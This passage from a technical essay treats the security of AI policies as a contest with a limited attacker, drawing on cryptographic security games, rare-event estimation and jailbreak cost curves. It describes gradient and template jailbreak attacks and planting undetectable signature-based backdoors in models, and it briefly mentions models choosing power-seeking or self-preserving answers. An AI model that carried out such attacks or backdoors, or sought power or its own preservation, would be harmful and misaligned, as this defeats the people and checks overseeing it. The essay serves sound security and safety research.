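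The scoring also affected the ranking. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinity for an estimate of zero. Because their methods often returned zero, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They ran the benchmark again with a score that stays finite at zero. The importance sampling methods often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

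Parulekar and Liu added a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be treated as nine successive one-in-ten events. The method keeps the simulated internal states that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats until some of them produce it. It then multiplies the fractions that survived each step. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer one. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety tester should prefer the second scoring, since an underestimate makes a dangerous model look safe. Some of the new method's worst underestimates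 came from a poor match between the assumed and the real distribution of internal states.

These experiments test cases very different from the failures that worry the centre. They cover single tokens, models of up to four layers, and inputs whose tokens are random and independent. Wu and Hilton note that a developer worried about one particular token could simply block it.

### Forecasting at the scale of deployment

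Jones and colleagues worked with full-size chat models without using their internals. They extrapolated the trend in the highest elicitation probabilities to forecast the risk from the worst query in a deployment, the share of queries above a given risk, and the chance that at least one reply in the deployment does harm. This last figure can be high even when every query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, at least one harmful reply is almost certain.

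To simulate misuse, researchers in one study had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler model 72%. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among up to 500,000. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

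They also forecast failures that nobody was trying to cause. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those companies give a chatbot, for uses such as sales or medicine. Then they measured how often the model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler forecasting model. The rarity standard is most convincing here, because the inputs were varied and none were attacks.

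Jones and colleagues give another reason to prefer forecasting to a deliberate search for failures. An optimizer may find a failure too rare to come up in practice, and a developer could waste effort fixing it. The optimizer may also miss real failures by searching in the wrong place. The argument is reasonable if future queries resemble past ones, as their method assumes. Their tests covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the samples, and forecasting from a thousand queries to billions would mean extrapolating a thousand times further.

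### When rarity and difficulty agree

If a policy fails on a fraction p of inputs, an attacker who draws inputs at random from the same distribution needs 1/p tries on average to find a failure. Against such an attacker, the failure rate therefore determines the average number of tries, and vice versa.

If an attacker's way of choosing inputs makes each try M times as likely to hit a failing input, the average number of tries falls to about 1/(Mp). Whenever importance sampling gave an estimate above zero in Wu and Hilton's tests, it had found a real triggering input within 65,536 runs. For an event with a probability of one in ten million, blind search would need at least 150 times as many runs on average. With the SHA-256 model, M stays close to 1 for anyone without an astronomical amount of computing power, so the rarity of failing inputs is a good measure of how hard they are to find,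 but in a model that fits Wolf's assumptions, M can be enormous.

The failure rate p depends on the policy and the stated distribution, but M also depends on the person or process choosing the inputs. The disagreement between the rarity standard and Christiano's depends on how those inputs are chosen. If inputs arrive without regard to whether they cause failures, M is 1 and counting failures is enough. If an attacker or a training process selects inputs because they cause failures, the failure rate can be wrong by an unknown factor. Defenders could try to bring the two standards together by measuring the failure rate on the attacker's distribution, as the Alignment Research Center suggests for red teams. But they would have to describe that distribution in advance, which is difficult when attackers adapt.

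The source of inputs can also change after testing. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. If other drivers learn that the car always gives way and start driving more aggressively around it, the measured rate may no longer hold. These drivers choose their moves according to how the car responds, even though they aren't trying to cause a crash.

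## The definition as a contest with a limited attacker

A defender can't list every way an attacker might choose inputs to make a policy fail. Cryptographers have the same problem, since a cipher has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. They specify what an attacker may see and what resources she may use, but not how she attacks. Goldwasser and Micali introduced this approach, which according to *Formalization of security* (2026) underlies the overwhelming majority of modern cryptographic proofs. A proof has to show that every program with limited resources, including programs that make random choices, has only a small chance of winning.

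Cryptographers call the contest a security game. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes it as one in which a challenger sets up the system honestly, an adversary sends any queries the rules allow, and a stated condition determines whether the adversary has won.

### The rules of the contest

Christiano's definition fits this form once someone supplies the parts he left open. Let π(·|x) be the policy's distribution over outputs for an input x. A badness test B(x, y) returns 1 if the output y is bad behaviour in response to x, and 0 otherwise. Writing such a test is hard, but suppose that one exists. The failure probability of an input is then

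f(x) = Pr[B(x, y) = 1], with y drawn from π(·|x)

and x is a failing input if f(x) is above a threshold δ.

The rules also specify the attacker's access, which may be limited to queries or include the weights. Her budget t covers all the resources she uses, measured in a single unit. She stops within the budget and names one input, and she wins if the policy fails on it.

A policy is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker in the stated class who spends at most t wins with probability above ε. The probability is over the attacker's random choices and the randomness in the policy's replies. Taken literally, "no attacker" includes a program that has a failing input written into it and prints it, so the definition is useful only if something rules such programs out.

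The threshold δ causes problems whether it is set low or high. If an input fails one time in 100, a tester needs about 300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and if it fails one time in a million, she needs about 3 million. But when δ is 1/100, a policy that misbehaves one time in 200 on every input has no failing inputs and counts as perfectly secure, although anyone who sends it a few hundred messages will probably get a bad reply. Christiano would leave that fault to reliability amplification.

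Judging the attacker on a single reply avoids the threshold. She names an input, the policy answers once, and she wins if the answer is bad. If she wins with probability at most ε, she names a failing input with probability at most ε/δ, because each failing input produces a bad reply more than δ of the time. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in 100, the second limit is one in 10,000.

### Why the budget is a fixed number

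Many cryptographic definitions set no fixed budget for the attacker. They require the attacker's advantage over guessing to shrink towards zero as the key gets longer, and they allow the attacker's running time to grow, but no faster than some polynomial in the key length. Such a definition describes an infinite family of systems, one for each key length, and Lee points out in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* that it gives no guidance on which length to choose.

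A trained model has a fixed number of parameters, a maximum input length, and no key that anyone could lengthen. Suppose the toy policy used a code of κ bits. Trying every code takes 2^κ attempts, which grows faster than any polynomial, so the whole family would be secure under the definition. That wouldn't establish the security of any single policy in the family, and an attacker may be able to break the one with κ = 40 in minutes. For a model that a developer is about to release, a useful security statement gives a number for the attacker's resources and a number for the highest success rate possible with less than that.

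In Christiano's plan, the number of amplification rounds can grow. If the first policy takes t₀ to break and each round doubles that, the policy after n rounds takes 2ⁿt₀. But developers deploy the model from one particular round, and its users need to know what attack budget that model withstands.

*Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability*, by Watanabe and Yasunaga, allows any unit of cost for which doing a task ℓ times costs ℓ times as much as doing it once. Computing steps and numbers of queries meet this condition, but elapsed time does not if the attacker can run many machines in parallel.

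### Security in bits

Cryptographers usually reduce the pair (t, ε) to one number, called the bits of security, which is the smallest value of log₂(t/ε) that any attacker achieves. The model for this is a lock with a secret key of λ bits. Lee describes the two extreme attacks on it. One tries all 2^λ keys and always succeeds, and the other guesses once and succeeds with probability 1/2^λ. The ratio t/ε is 2^λ for both.

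The ratio also approximates the work needed for near-certain success. An attacker who succeeds with probability ε after t units of work can start again when she fails. After 1/ε runs she has done t/ε units of work and has succeeded with probability about 63%. To reach 99% she needs about 4.6/ε runs, which adds 2.2 bits. Watanabe and Yasunaga turn this argument into a definition, in which the bits of security are the logarithm of the total work needed to win with high probability, such as 0.99.

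For the toy policy, an attacker who can only send messages and tries t different codes succeeds with probability t/2⁴⁰. The policy is therefore (t, t/2⁴⁰)-secure against her for any t up to 2⁴⁰, and the ratio of t to her success probability is always 2⁴⁰, or 40 bits. If she tries 1,000 codes a second for a day, her chance of success is about 1 in 12,700.

The policy has fewer bits of security when the attacker has better access. If one unit of cost is a millisecond, the time a single message takes at that rate, then reading the code out of the program in five minutes costs 300,000 units, or about 18 bits. If the program stores only a hash and she can test a billion codes a second on her own machine, the full search takes 1.1 million milliseconds, or 20 bits. Counted in guesses, the hashed version still has 40 bits. Against someone who already knows the code, the policy has 0 bits. A policy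 with no failing input has infinitely many bits, because ε is zero for every attacker.

Measured in bits, the difficulty of finding a failure by blind search is log₂(1/p), where p is the policy's failure rate. An attacker whose tries are M times as likely to succeed reduces that difficulty by log₂ M bits. Christiano guesses that M is between ten and a thousand for people trying to exploit a careful person, which would reduce the difficulty by about 3 to 10 bits.

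Restarting after a failure does not always work against a trained policy. In the search games that Watanabe and Yasunaga study, the challenger draws a new secret for every run, whereas a deployed model stays the same. Suppose an attack breaks one trained model in a thousand and never works on the others. An attacker who tries it on a different model each time will probably succeed within a few thousand runs, but one who keeps trying it on the same model will succeed on the first run or never. The ratio t/ε therefore predicts the work needed to break a particular model only if ε comes from randomness in the attack, not in training.

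Cryptographers have also had to revise the formula for games in which the attacker only tells two cases apart. A coin flip wins such a game half the time, so they measure the attacker's advantage over guessing. Lee gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. If the seed has 128 bits, a known type of quick test can tell the output from true randomness with an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁴. The usual ratio then gives little more than 64 bits of security, although cryptographers expect an ideal generator with a 128-bit seed to have 128.

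Micciancio and Walter proposed a revision in 2018, which Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, set out and develop. The attacker may answer "don't know". If she is right with probability β and wrong with probability β′, her advantage is

(β − β′)² / (β + β′)

which for a forced choice is the square of the old advantage, so that 2⁻⁶⁴ becomes 2⁻¹²⁸. Search games keep log₂(t/ε), and finding a failing input is a search game, so Christiano's definition can use the simple formula.

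A tester who wants to know whether a policy has any hidden failure is playing a game with two cases. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the toy policy contains a bad code, and the tester tries one code. If she sees the failure she answers "yes", and otherwise "don't know". She is right with probability 2⁻⁴¹ and never wrong, so the policy has at most 41 bits of protection against detection. If she had to say "no" whenever she saw nothing, she would be wrong almost half the time, and her advantage under the formula would be only 2⁻⁸⁰. The definition allows "don't know" so that a rare but certain discovery gets proper weight.

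### Equal ratios, different threats

An attacker who takes one step and succeeds with probability one in a million has a ratio t/ε of a million, as does an attacker who takes a million steps and always succeeds. Both attackers put the policy at about 20 bits of security, but a developer should not treat them alike.

If a million people each make one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63%. None of them has put in any effort beyond that, and a limit of 100 messages per user would not stop them. The same limit would force the million-step attacker to open 10,000 accounts if she has to send her queries to the live system. But she can count on succeeding, and if the input she finds keeps working, she can reuse or publish it.

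Which attacker is worse depends on the harm. If a single bad reply is a disaster, a million casual attempts are as dangerous as one determined attacker, and harder to police. If the harm requires 50 bad replies in a row, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance, the casual attacker succeeds with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. An attacker with a reusable input gets all 50 after a single search.

Micciancio and Schultz-Wu describe (c, s)-security, which Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell introduced in 2022. Roughly, for every attack, either the system has c bits of security in the usual sense or the attack's advantage is below 2⁻ˢ, however much computation it uses. Designers typically ask for c of at least 128 and accept s = 80. A one-step attack that succeeds with probability 2⁻⁹⁰ would reduce a system to 90 bits on the usual measure and fail a 128-bit requirement, but s = 80 allows it because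 success is so unlikely.

A developer could also publish the whole curve of ε against t. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure such curves for language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They attack a model with up to ten queries for each harmful request in a standard set, and count the arithmetic operations that the model, any helper model and the automatic judge perform. At each query limit, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations performed. Their summary figure is the number of operations needed to succeed on half the requests.

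For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, this figure was about 400 trillion operations for an attack that uses the model's gradients and 23 trillion for one that applies ready-made templates. Only the attack that needs fewer operations matters for (t, ε)-security, since the definition covers every attacker in the class. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the figure as infinite when a method never reaches half, as happened with the gradient attack on the 4B version of Qwen3. The template attack reached half on that model with 21 trillion operations, so an infinite entry means only that one method did not reach half within ten queries.

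Their curve differs from the definition in other ways. Its horizontal axis is the average effort attackers used, including those who succeeded early and stopped, while t is the most effort an attacker may use. Its vertical axis is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, so a model that always fails on half the topics and never on the rest looks the same as one that fails half the time on each. Testing three methods can show only that a model is no more secure than the curve indicates, since a fourth might take less effort.

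### A sampler is an attacker with one attempt

Christiano's alternative wording, from his exchange with Wei Dai, covers every input distribution that is easy enough to sample from. A sampler is a program that makes some random choices and outputs an input. With D for the distribution it samples from, the requirement is that

The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs, which must have a sampler that costs at most t. The attacker draws an input x from D, and the policy π responds with an output y drawn from π(·|x). The attacker wins if B(x, y) = 1, meaning that the policy has failed on x. The policy is secure against attackers with limit t, up to failure probability ε, if Pr[B(x, y) = 1] ≤ ε for every such D.

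The definition is equivalent to the contest judged on a single reply. An attacker who is limited to t and names an input is a sampler, meaning a program that makes random choices and outputs an input, so ε limits her chance of success. Conversely, anyone can enter the contest by running a sampler once and submitting its output.

The two versions agree only if the sampler may use the policy as freely as the attacker may, and Christiano did not specify whether it may. If the sampler cannot consult the policy, the requirement covers only people who choose an input before seeing any replies. Against the toy policy, such a sampler hits the bad code with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. A sampler that first tries 1,000 codes on a private copy of the policy, then submits the one that worked, if any, is about a thousand times more likely to hit it.

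Trials on a private copy do no harm until the attacker uses what she has learned, whereas the first successful trial on a live system does damage immediately. If she submits N independent draws from the same sampler to the live system, her chance of getting at least one bad reply is at most Nε. This bound does not cover an attacker who adjusts each attempt to the last reply, unless the budget is large enough to count the whole sequence as one sampler.

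Written this way, the three standards differ mainly in which distributions they cover. Rarity covers one distribution, and Christiano's standard covers every distribution that someone could sample from within the budget. The strictest standard covers every possible distribution, including one that always returns a single failing input, and sets ε to zero.

### The price of the input itself

The budget t pays for finding a failing input, which may be cheap or expensive to use once found. Research on spam filters and fraud detectors concentrates on the second expense. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, consider an attacker who starts from an example x that the classifier catches and changes it step by step until it gets through. Each change has a price, and C(x, x′) is the total price of the cheapest route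 from x to x′. The minimal adversarial cost is

c* = min C(x, x′), over all x′ that the attacker can reach and that the classifier gets wrong.

Kulynych and colleagues measure a classifier's security by c*, the lowest cost of changing an input so that it evades the classifier. In their example, a detector judges Twitter accounts by age and number of replies, and each change of one day or one reply costs one unit. If an account needs three more days to pass as human, c* is 3. The measure assumes an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, and it leaves out the work of finding the lowest-cost changes.

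Kulynych and colleagues note that if the attacker can make up to 30 changes to each feature, the graph of possible changes could have up to 4³⁰, or 2⁶⁰, nodes, and visiting them all at one per nanosecond would take 36 years. This bound is far too high for their own example, which has only 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct accounts within that range, but it would be accurate for a detector that used 30 features with four possible values each. They avoid searching the whole graph by estimating the remaining cost to decide where to look next, and for some classifiers they can still prove that the route they find has the lowest cost.

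Either of the two costs can be high while the other is low. In the toy policy, the bad code is no harder to send than any other message, but finding it takes up to 2⁴⁰ tries. If a detector trusts every account more than five years old, anyone who knows the rule immediately knows an input that will fail, but must wait five years or buy an old account to use it. The attacker incurs the search cost once and the price of the input every time she uses it. A high c* therefore still protects a system after somebody publishes the method, whereas a high search cost does not. Every message to a chatbot takes about the same effort to type, so the price of the input offers little protection and the chatbot's security depends almost entirely on the search cost.

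### When limits on computation help

Proofs about classifier robustness usually allow the attacker unlimited computing power. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* whether a classifier could be safe only because attackers lack that power. In their game, the challenger trains a classifier and draws a fresh example x. The attacker sees x, may query the classifier, and wins by changing x slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The classifier is computationally robust if no attacker in a chosen class wins much more often than some base rate.

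One construction gives a learning problem that separates attackers with polynomial running time from attackers with unlimited time. It starts with any classifier that small changes to the input can fool, and attaches to each example a digital signature, a short string that nobody can feasibly forge without a secret key. The new classifier refuses to label an example whose signature fails a check, so an attacker who alters the example has to produce a matching signature. An attacker with polynomial running time can't do this, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one fits, and then succeeds about as often as against the original classifier.

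Each example carries its own key for checking the signature, so an attacker might try to substitute her own key. Garg and colleagues encode the key so that replacing it would alter the example too much to count as a small change. In another construction, the classifier must always pick one of two labels. Polynomial-time attackers almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computation fool it about half the time, so its answers against them are no better than guesses.

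This proves that a classifier can meet the "hard to find" standard and fail the "none exist" standard. The proof relies on the rule that changes must be small. In Christiano's contest the attacker may submit any input, so she could write a new example, make her own pair of keys and sign it. The toy policy with a hashed code is a better guide to that contest, because its failing input stays hidden even when the attacker may submit any input, provided the code is long enough. Garg and colleagues also show that if limited attackers do worse than unlimited ones on a problem whose examples are easy to generate, there must be puzzles with solutions that no efficient program can find.

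Garg and colleagues limit the attacker's computation, but limits on computation can also hurt the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) presents classification tasks for which a robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, but no efficient learner of a broad type can find it. Garg and colleagues place a 2019 paper by Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan in the same line of work. These results leave open a bad case for Christiano's plan, in which a policy with a very high search cost exists but no feasible amount of training produces it.

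### A contest for language models

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a game of this kind for language models and the software agents built from them. A rule φ takes the prompt, the context (such as a company's instructions or a retrieved document) and a single reply, and returns 1 if the reply is acceptable. Separate switches determine whether the attacker can see the trained model, query it, choose the context or tamper with the training data. The game trains the model, gives the attacker whatever access the switches allow, and runs the model once on a prompt she chooses. She wins if φ returns 0, unless the win is trivial, for instance because she trained the model to claim that elephants can fly and then asked it whether they can.

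They first define how well the system works when nobody interferes. A system is p-complete if, for every efficient program that writes prompts without seeing the model, the result is acceptable with a probability of at least p. This is very close to Christiano's requirement about easily sampled distributions, except that it has no budget. It is more demanding than the label suggests, because "every efficient program" includes programs written to produce the worst prompts their programmers can think of.

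An attacker's advantage is her chance of winning minus (1 − p), the failure rate that completeness already allows. If p is 0.95 and she makes the system fail 30% of the time, her advantage is 0.25. The system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε. A low ε therefore doesn't guarantee a low failure rate, because a system with p = 0.5 could be ε-secure with ε = 0 and still fail on half of an attacker's prompts.

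Villa and colleagues use the game to analyze a system built from two models, one that proposes answers and one that accepts or rejects them. They sketch a proof that the system is complete and secure if both models are. They expect the second model to need about as much complexity as the first, so adding it does not make the problem easy.

Their definition has an ε but no t. It covers every attacker who runs in polynomial time, which has no clear meaning for one model of fixed size. Because the game includes training, ε also averages over all the models that training might have produced, so a small ε does not guarantee that a particular model is secure. If one training run in a thousand gave a model that anyone could break, ε could still be as low as 0.001. A definition that measures the security of a particular released model would have to start the game after training and replace "polynomial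 time" with a numerical time limit.

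## The attacker who already knows a failing input

The most serious formal objection to the definition arises because the game starts after training, when the policy no longer changes. The attackers that (t, ε)-security covers include a program with a failing input already written into it. This program prints the input and wins every time, using almost no resources. Perhaps nobody knows what the program is, but the definition depends only on whether it exists.

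### A collision in two print statements

Cryptographers ran into this problem with hash functions, which turn inputs of almost any length into outputs of a fixed length. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output, and many systems rely on nobody finding one. Collisions must exist because there are more inputs than outputs. SHA-1, for many years a standard hash function, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible outputs, but there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs of 256 bits alone. Bellare and Rogaway point out in their textbook chapter *Hash Functions* that some program with just two print statements therefore outputs a collision, so printing one cannot be computationally hard. The only difficulty is that people don't know which program does it.

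Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that for any hash function with n-bit outputs, some attacker finds a collision with certainty, using a program whose length and running time are both proportional to n. When cryptographers call a function collision-resistant, they mean that no human knows an efficient attack on it, and there is no obvious way to express that mathematically.

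The same argument applies to a trained policy. Suppose that a fixed policy π misbehaves on some input x₀ with probability above the threshold δ. Because π accepts only inputs up to some maximum length, x₀ is a finite string, and some program prints it. That program uses neither queries nor the weights, so limiting the attacker's access does not exclude it. Its cost is roughly the length of x₀. Once the budget t covers that cost, π is not (t, ε)-secure for any ε below 1. If π has no failing input, it is secure at every budget. Read literally, Christiano's standard therefore becomes the strictest one, which requires that no failing input exist.

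For the toy policy, the hard-coded attacker prints the same 40 bits whether the policy stores its bad code readably or as a hash, so the definition gives both versions the same security. For a language model, the least cost over all attacking programs is at most about the length of the shortest failing prompt. Wolf and colleagues put that length at a few sentences for models that fit their assumptions.

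A counting argument proves that hash functions have collisions, but no such argument shows that a trained policy has a failing input. Taken literally, the policy's search cost is therefore trivial if a failing input exists, since an attacker could already know it, and infinite if none exists. For most policies, nobody can tell which is the case.

A definition that covers an infinite family of functions avoids the problem. Rogaway shows that one definition can cover hash functions of every output length if each attacker must be a single program that works at all lengths, because no program can contain infinitely many collisions. But a released model has a fixed size, so an attacker can break it with a single stored failing input.

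### Drawing the policy at random

Cryptographers traditionally replace the single function with a large family of functions, each with a number called its key. The attacker receives a randomly chosen key and must find a collision for that function. If there are enough keys, no short program can contain a collision for every function in the family.

Bellare and Rogaway set out versions of this game that differ in how much the attacker must decide before the draw. They note that if she must name both inputs beforehand, her running time doesn't matter, because her program could already contain the best possible pair.

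For policies, the training run could serve as the random draw. If an attacker has to name her input before training, her best choice is the input most likely to make the trained policy fail. If some input makes 30% of the policies that training might produce fail, she can succeed 30% of the time with almost no computation. An attacker who sees the trained policy before choosing can do better than 30%, but only by spending more computation on search, so her chance of success depends on her budget again.

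Rogaway finds this approach unnatural for SHA-1. One could treat SHA-1's starting constant as its key, but NIST never said that it picked the constant at random, and a method for finding collisions with one constant would probably work with others. Neural networks fit the approach better because developers start training from random parameters. But a key has to change which inputs fail, and random starting parameters often don't. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) starts from the finding that an altered image designed to fool one classifier is likely to fool another trained independently. The weaknesses that worried Christiano are even less likely to vary with the starting parameters, because they come from the human judges.

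Shi and colleagues randomize the learning problem itself. To sort images into N classes, the developer trains M simpler yes-or-no classifiers. For each classifier, the developer flips a coin for every class to decide whether that class's images count as "yes" or "no", so each class gets a random sequence of M answers. To label an image, the system collects the M classifiers' answers and picks the class with the closest sequence. It declines to answer if even that sequence differs from the collected answers in a fraction r or more of the places.

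The attacker starts from an image that the system labels correctly and may change it slightly. She wins if the system then gives a wrong label, but not if it declines to answer. The sequences for two classes differ in about half their places, so she has to flip nearly all the answers in those places without knowing where they are. The developer keeps the coin flips secret, and they act as a key.

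The proof rests on an unproved assumption that any fixed change to an image fails, with some probability q that isn't negligible, to flip one of the simple classifiers. The assumption sets no limit on computing power, since the coins fall after the attacker has committed herself. If r is less than q/2, her chance of fooling the whole system is at most

exp(−2M(q/2 − r)²)

With q = 0.5 and r = 0.1, this is about 1% for 100 simple classifiers and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for 1,000. (The proof adds up her chances over all the wrong classes, so strictly the bound needs a further factor of N − 1. With ten classes, the 1% becomes 10%.)

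The guarantee covers an attacker who sends all her queries at once. Shi and colleagues also tested ten rounds of queries, with encouraging results, but neither the proof nor the tests cover direct attacks that use at least 10,000 queries, each chosen using earlier answers. They also checked the assumption on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It held for most pairs of classes, but an attacker could get many of the images classified as "frog" regardless of the coin flips, so the key gave effectively no protection there. They suspect that the network learns to detect frogs no matter which classes it has to group with them.

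Prepared attackers exploit gaps of this kind in hash functions too. Freitag, Ghoshal and Komargodski, in *Optimal Security for Keyed Hash Functions*, consider an attacker who studies a function for as long as she likes, stores S bits of notes, and makes T evaluations after learning the key. With κ-bit keys and n-bit outputs, she can always succeed with a probability of roughly

S/2^κ + T²/2ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the attacker's notes cover the key, and the second is the chance of finding a collision from scratch. A widely used design, on which SHA-1 is based, mixes in the key only at the first step, which raises her chance to about ST²/2ⁿ. For a function of SHA-1's size, with about 1,000 terabytes of notes and about three days of fast computing, her chance rises from about 2⁻⁶⁰ to about 1 in 128. Freitag and colleagues remove the weakness by feeding the key into every step.

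The first term shows how many different policies a developer would need. If the developer trains 1,000 versions and releases one at random, an attacker who has a failing input for each version has one for whichever is released. The protection also ends on release, because someone who can study the chosen model for a year has enough time to prepare against it.

### Counting only attackers that people can write down

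Rogaway proposes changing the theorems rather than the hash function. Cryptographers usually prove statements of the form "if an efficient attack on this system exists, then an efficient way to find collisions exists". For a fixed hash function, the second half is always true, so the theorem holds whether or not the system is secure. He replaces it with "if you know an efficient attack on this system, then you know an efficient way to find collisions", and requires the proof to show how to turn the attack into a way to find collisions.

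His first example is a signature scheme that hashes each message and signs the hash. The recipe runs the forger with fresh keys, signs whatever messages the forger requests, and records their hashes. When the forger produces a forged signature on a new message, the recipe compares that message's hash with the recorded ones. If it matches one, the two messages are a collision. Otherwise the forger has forged a signature on a new hash, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. The forger's success rate is therefore at most the sum of the success rates of two attacks, one that finds collisions and one that breaks the underlying scheme, and anyone who has the forger can run both.

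In a stronger form of the theorem, the recipe can use an attacker whose inner workings are unknown. The attacker could be a sealed device or, in Rogaway's example, a person whose brain does a task well. This form suits policies, because a skilled tester may be able to make a chatbot fail without being able to explain how.

Proving that an amplified policy A⁺ is at least as secure as A would then require writing out a program R that turns any attacker E against A⁺ into an attacker against A with little extra work. For meta-execution, R could run E to get an input on which A⁺ fails, run A⁺ on that input, and record every message that each copy of A receives. It would then apply the badness test to the copies' replies until it found a copy that misbehaved, and output the message that copy had received. The extra work is a few runs of A⁺, each taking a day in Christiano's example, plus the tests.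 The proof would also have to show that A⁺ fails only when one of its copies does, which some critics of meta-execution doubted.

A reduction of this kind can't show that each round doubles the attacker's work, as Christiano wants. R has to run E, so it does at least as much work as E. If E breaks A⁺ with certainty using t work, R breaks A using slightly more than t, which is no evidence that A was easier to break than A⁺.

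A reduction can show that an attacker's odds are worse against A⁺ than against A. Suppose A has 40 bits of security, and R turns every attacker who breaks A⁺ with probability ε into one who breaks A with probability √ε at the same cost. An attacker who spends 2²⁰ units then breaks A with probability at most 2⁻²⁰ and A⁺ with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. At 2⁴⁰ units, both limits reach 1, so the reduction no longer shows an improvement.

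The theorem of Shi and colleagues has this form. With 1,000 simple classifiers and r = 0.1, anyone who can fool the whole system 1% of the time can, with near certainty, compute a change that flips a single classifier at least 70% of the time. A proof that the time doubles would require R to read E's program and find a shortcut in it. Rogaway's weaker form, in which the recipe starts from the attacker's code, allows this, but Christiano did not propose such a shortcut for meta-execution.

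The approach also doesn't establish how secure A is. Rogaway acknowledges that his paper gives no guidance on recognizing a hash function for which people will never find collisions. He never defines when a fixed function counts as secure, and replies that definitions with numerical budgets never define this for anything. But if no one can find a collision for 100 years, his theorems imply that a system with such a proof is safe from forgers for that time, even though the two-line program existed all along.

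### Charging for preparation

Another repair keeps the hard-coded attacker in the class but also counts the work of finding the input she prints. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, show how much difference this makes. Cryptographers expect breaking P-256, a standard elliptic curve for public-key cryptography, to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. But an attacker with the right table of about 2⁸⁶ precomputed points could recover a secret key in about 2⁸⁶ steps. On the standard definition, which counts only the steps taken to run an attack, P-256 therefore has about 86 bits of security. Computing the table would take about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, so it would save work only for an attacker who broke more than about four trillion keys. Bernstein and Lange say that the problem lies in the definition and that users have nothing to worry about.

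Subtracting a standard allowance would not reliably correct for free preparation, because the effect of preparation varies from system to system. Bernstein and Lange estimate that it divides the exponent of the attack cost by 1.5 for elliptic curves and by only 1.16 for RSA, an older public-key system.

They recommend two changes to the definition. The first is to measure cost as chip area multiplied by running time, which gives large tables a high cost. By that measure, the table for P-256 brings no benefit. The second is to count only attacks that someone could construct.

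For a trained policy, the first change would achieve little, because a failing input takes up almost no space. Bernstein and Lange describe a similar case for AES, the standard cipher. There is probably a 24-byte string that lets a quick test distinguish AES with a 128-bit key from random data with an advantage of about 2⁻⁶¹, many orders of magnitude more than the usual conjectures allow. Finding it by the best known methods would mean trying about 2¹⁸⁹ candidates, with 2¹²⁸ hashes for each.

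So the attacker's total work has to include the search for the failing input. For the toy policy with the hashed code, this gives the answer we want, because all her guesses count, however quickly she prints the code afterwards. It is harder to decide when to start counting. If we start when the developer releases the policy, we leave out the work the attacker did to learn from earlier models. A defender should leave it out, because the attacker has already done it. If we start earlier, the total includes work that no attacker will have to do again.

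Cryptographers disagree about whether to leave an attacker's preparation out of the cost of an attack. Freitag and colleagues defend leaving it out because the definition then covers attackers who have done a lot of work in advance, and even attacks that nobody has discovered yet. They say that theorists widely regard this as the right model, though it may include unrealistic attackers. Bernstein and Lange object that a definition which allows infeasible attacks makes sensible conjectures false. Their objection is stronger for trained policies, because free preparation lowers the security estimate of a randomly keyed hash function by a calculable amount but reduces that of a fixed policy with a failing input to zero.

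### Planted backdoors

The hard-coded attacker can exist in practice, because a dishonest trainer can become one. She can plant a backdoor in a model, which is a hidden failure set off by inputs called triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, does this by adding a signature check to a finished model. The check treats some details of each input as a message and others as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. With the secret signing key, the trainer can turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly, while anyone else would have to forge a signature to make one.

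The trainer therefore needs almost no searching to find an input on which the policy fails, while the search is infeasible for outsiders, so no single number describes both situations. An outsider who reads the weights may learn that the model checks signatures, but she still can't produce a valid one.

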